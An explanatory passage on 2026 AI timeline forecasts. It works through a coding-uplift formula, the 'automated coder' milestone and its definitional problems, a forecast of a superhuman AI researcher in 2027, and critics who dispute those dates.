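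The group first extrapolated METR's time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that this had huge weaknesses, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite number would be enough. They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In their simplest model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate, so the waiting time is

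t = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would give and d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. The fraction is 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4 in an April survey, and with that figure the formula gives autumn 2027. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.04, the formula gives spring 2030. The forecasts that combined all their methods had medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland, whose 90th percentile was 2070.

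The milestone concerns one kind of work instead of every human ability, but it is less clear than it looks. In the August version, an automated coder exists once the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Suppose the engineers could produce 100 units of work without AI, the AI could produce 110 without them, and together they produce 150. The company would rather lose the engineers, so the AI qualifies, but it hasn't replaced them, because firing them would still cut output by 40 units. No company is likely to face this choice, and outsiders would have to estimate the answer from data that companies often keep private. An automated coder might also be useless to a nurse or a lawyer, so its arrival wouldn't count as AGI under the Charter, the institute's definition or most others.

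By November the group was focusing on later milestones. After METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over all of AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

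That last milestone is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, but it doesn't require a panel's agreement or set a price limit. The institute's experts gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100, or about 20% without that assumption. Here the definitions are similar but the forecasts are more than a decade apart, so most of the difference must come from the forecasters' expectations.

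Even people who take short timelines seriously dispute the new dates. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam argues, using data from inside Google and OpenAI, that AI completes much shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing.
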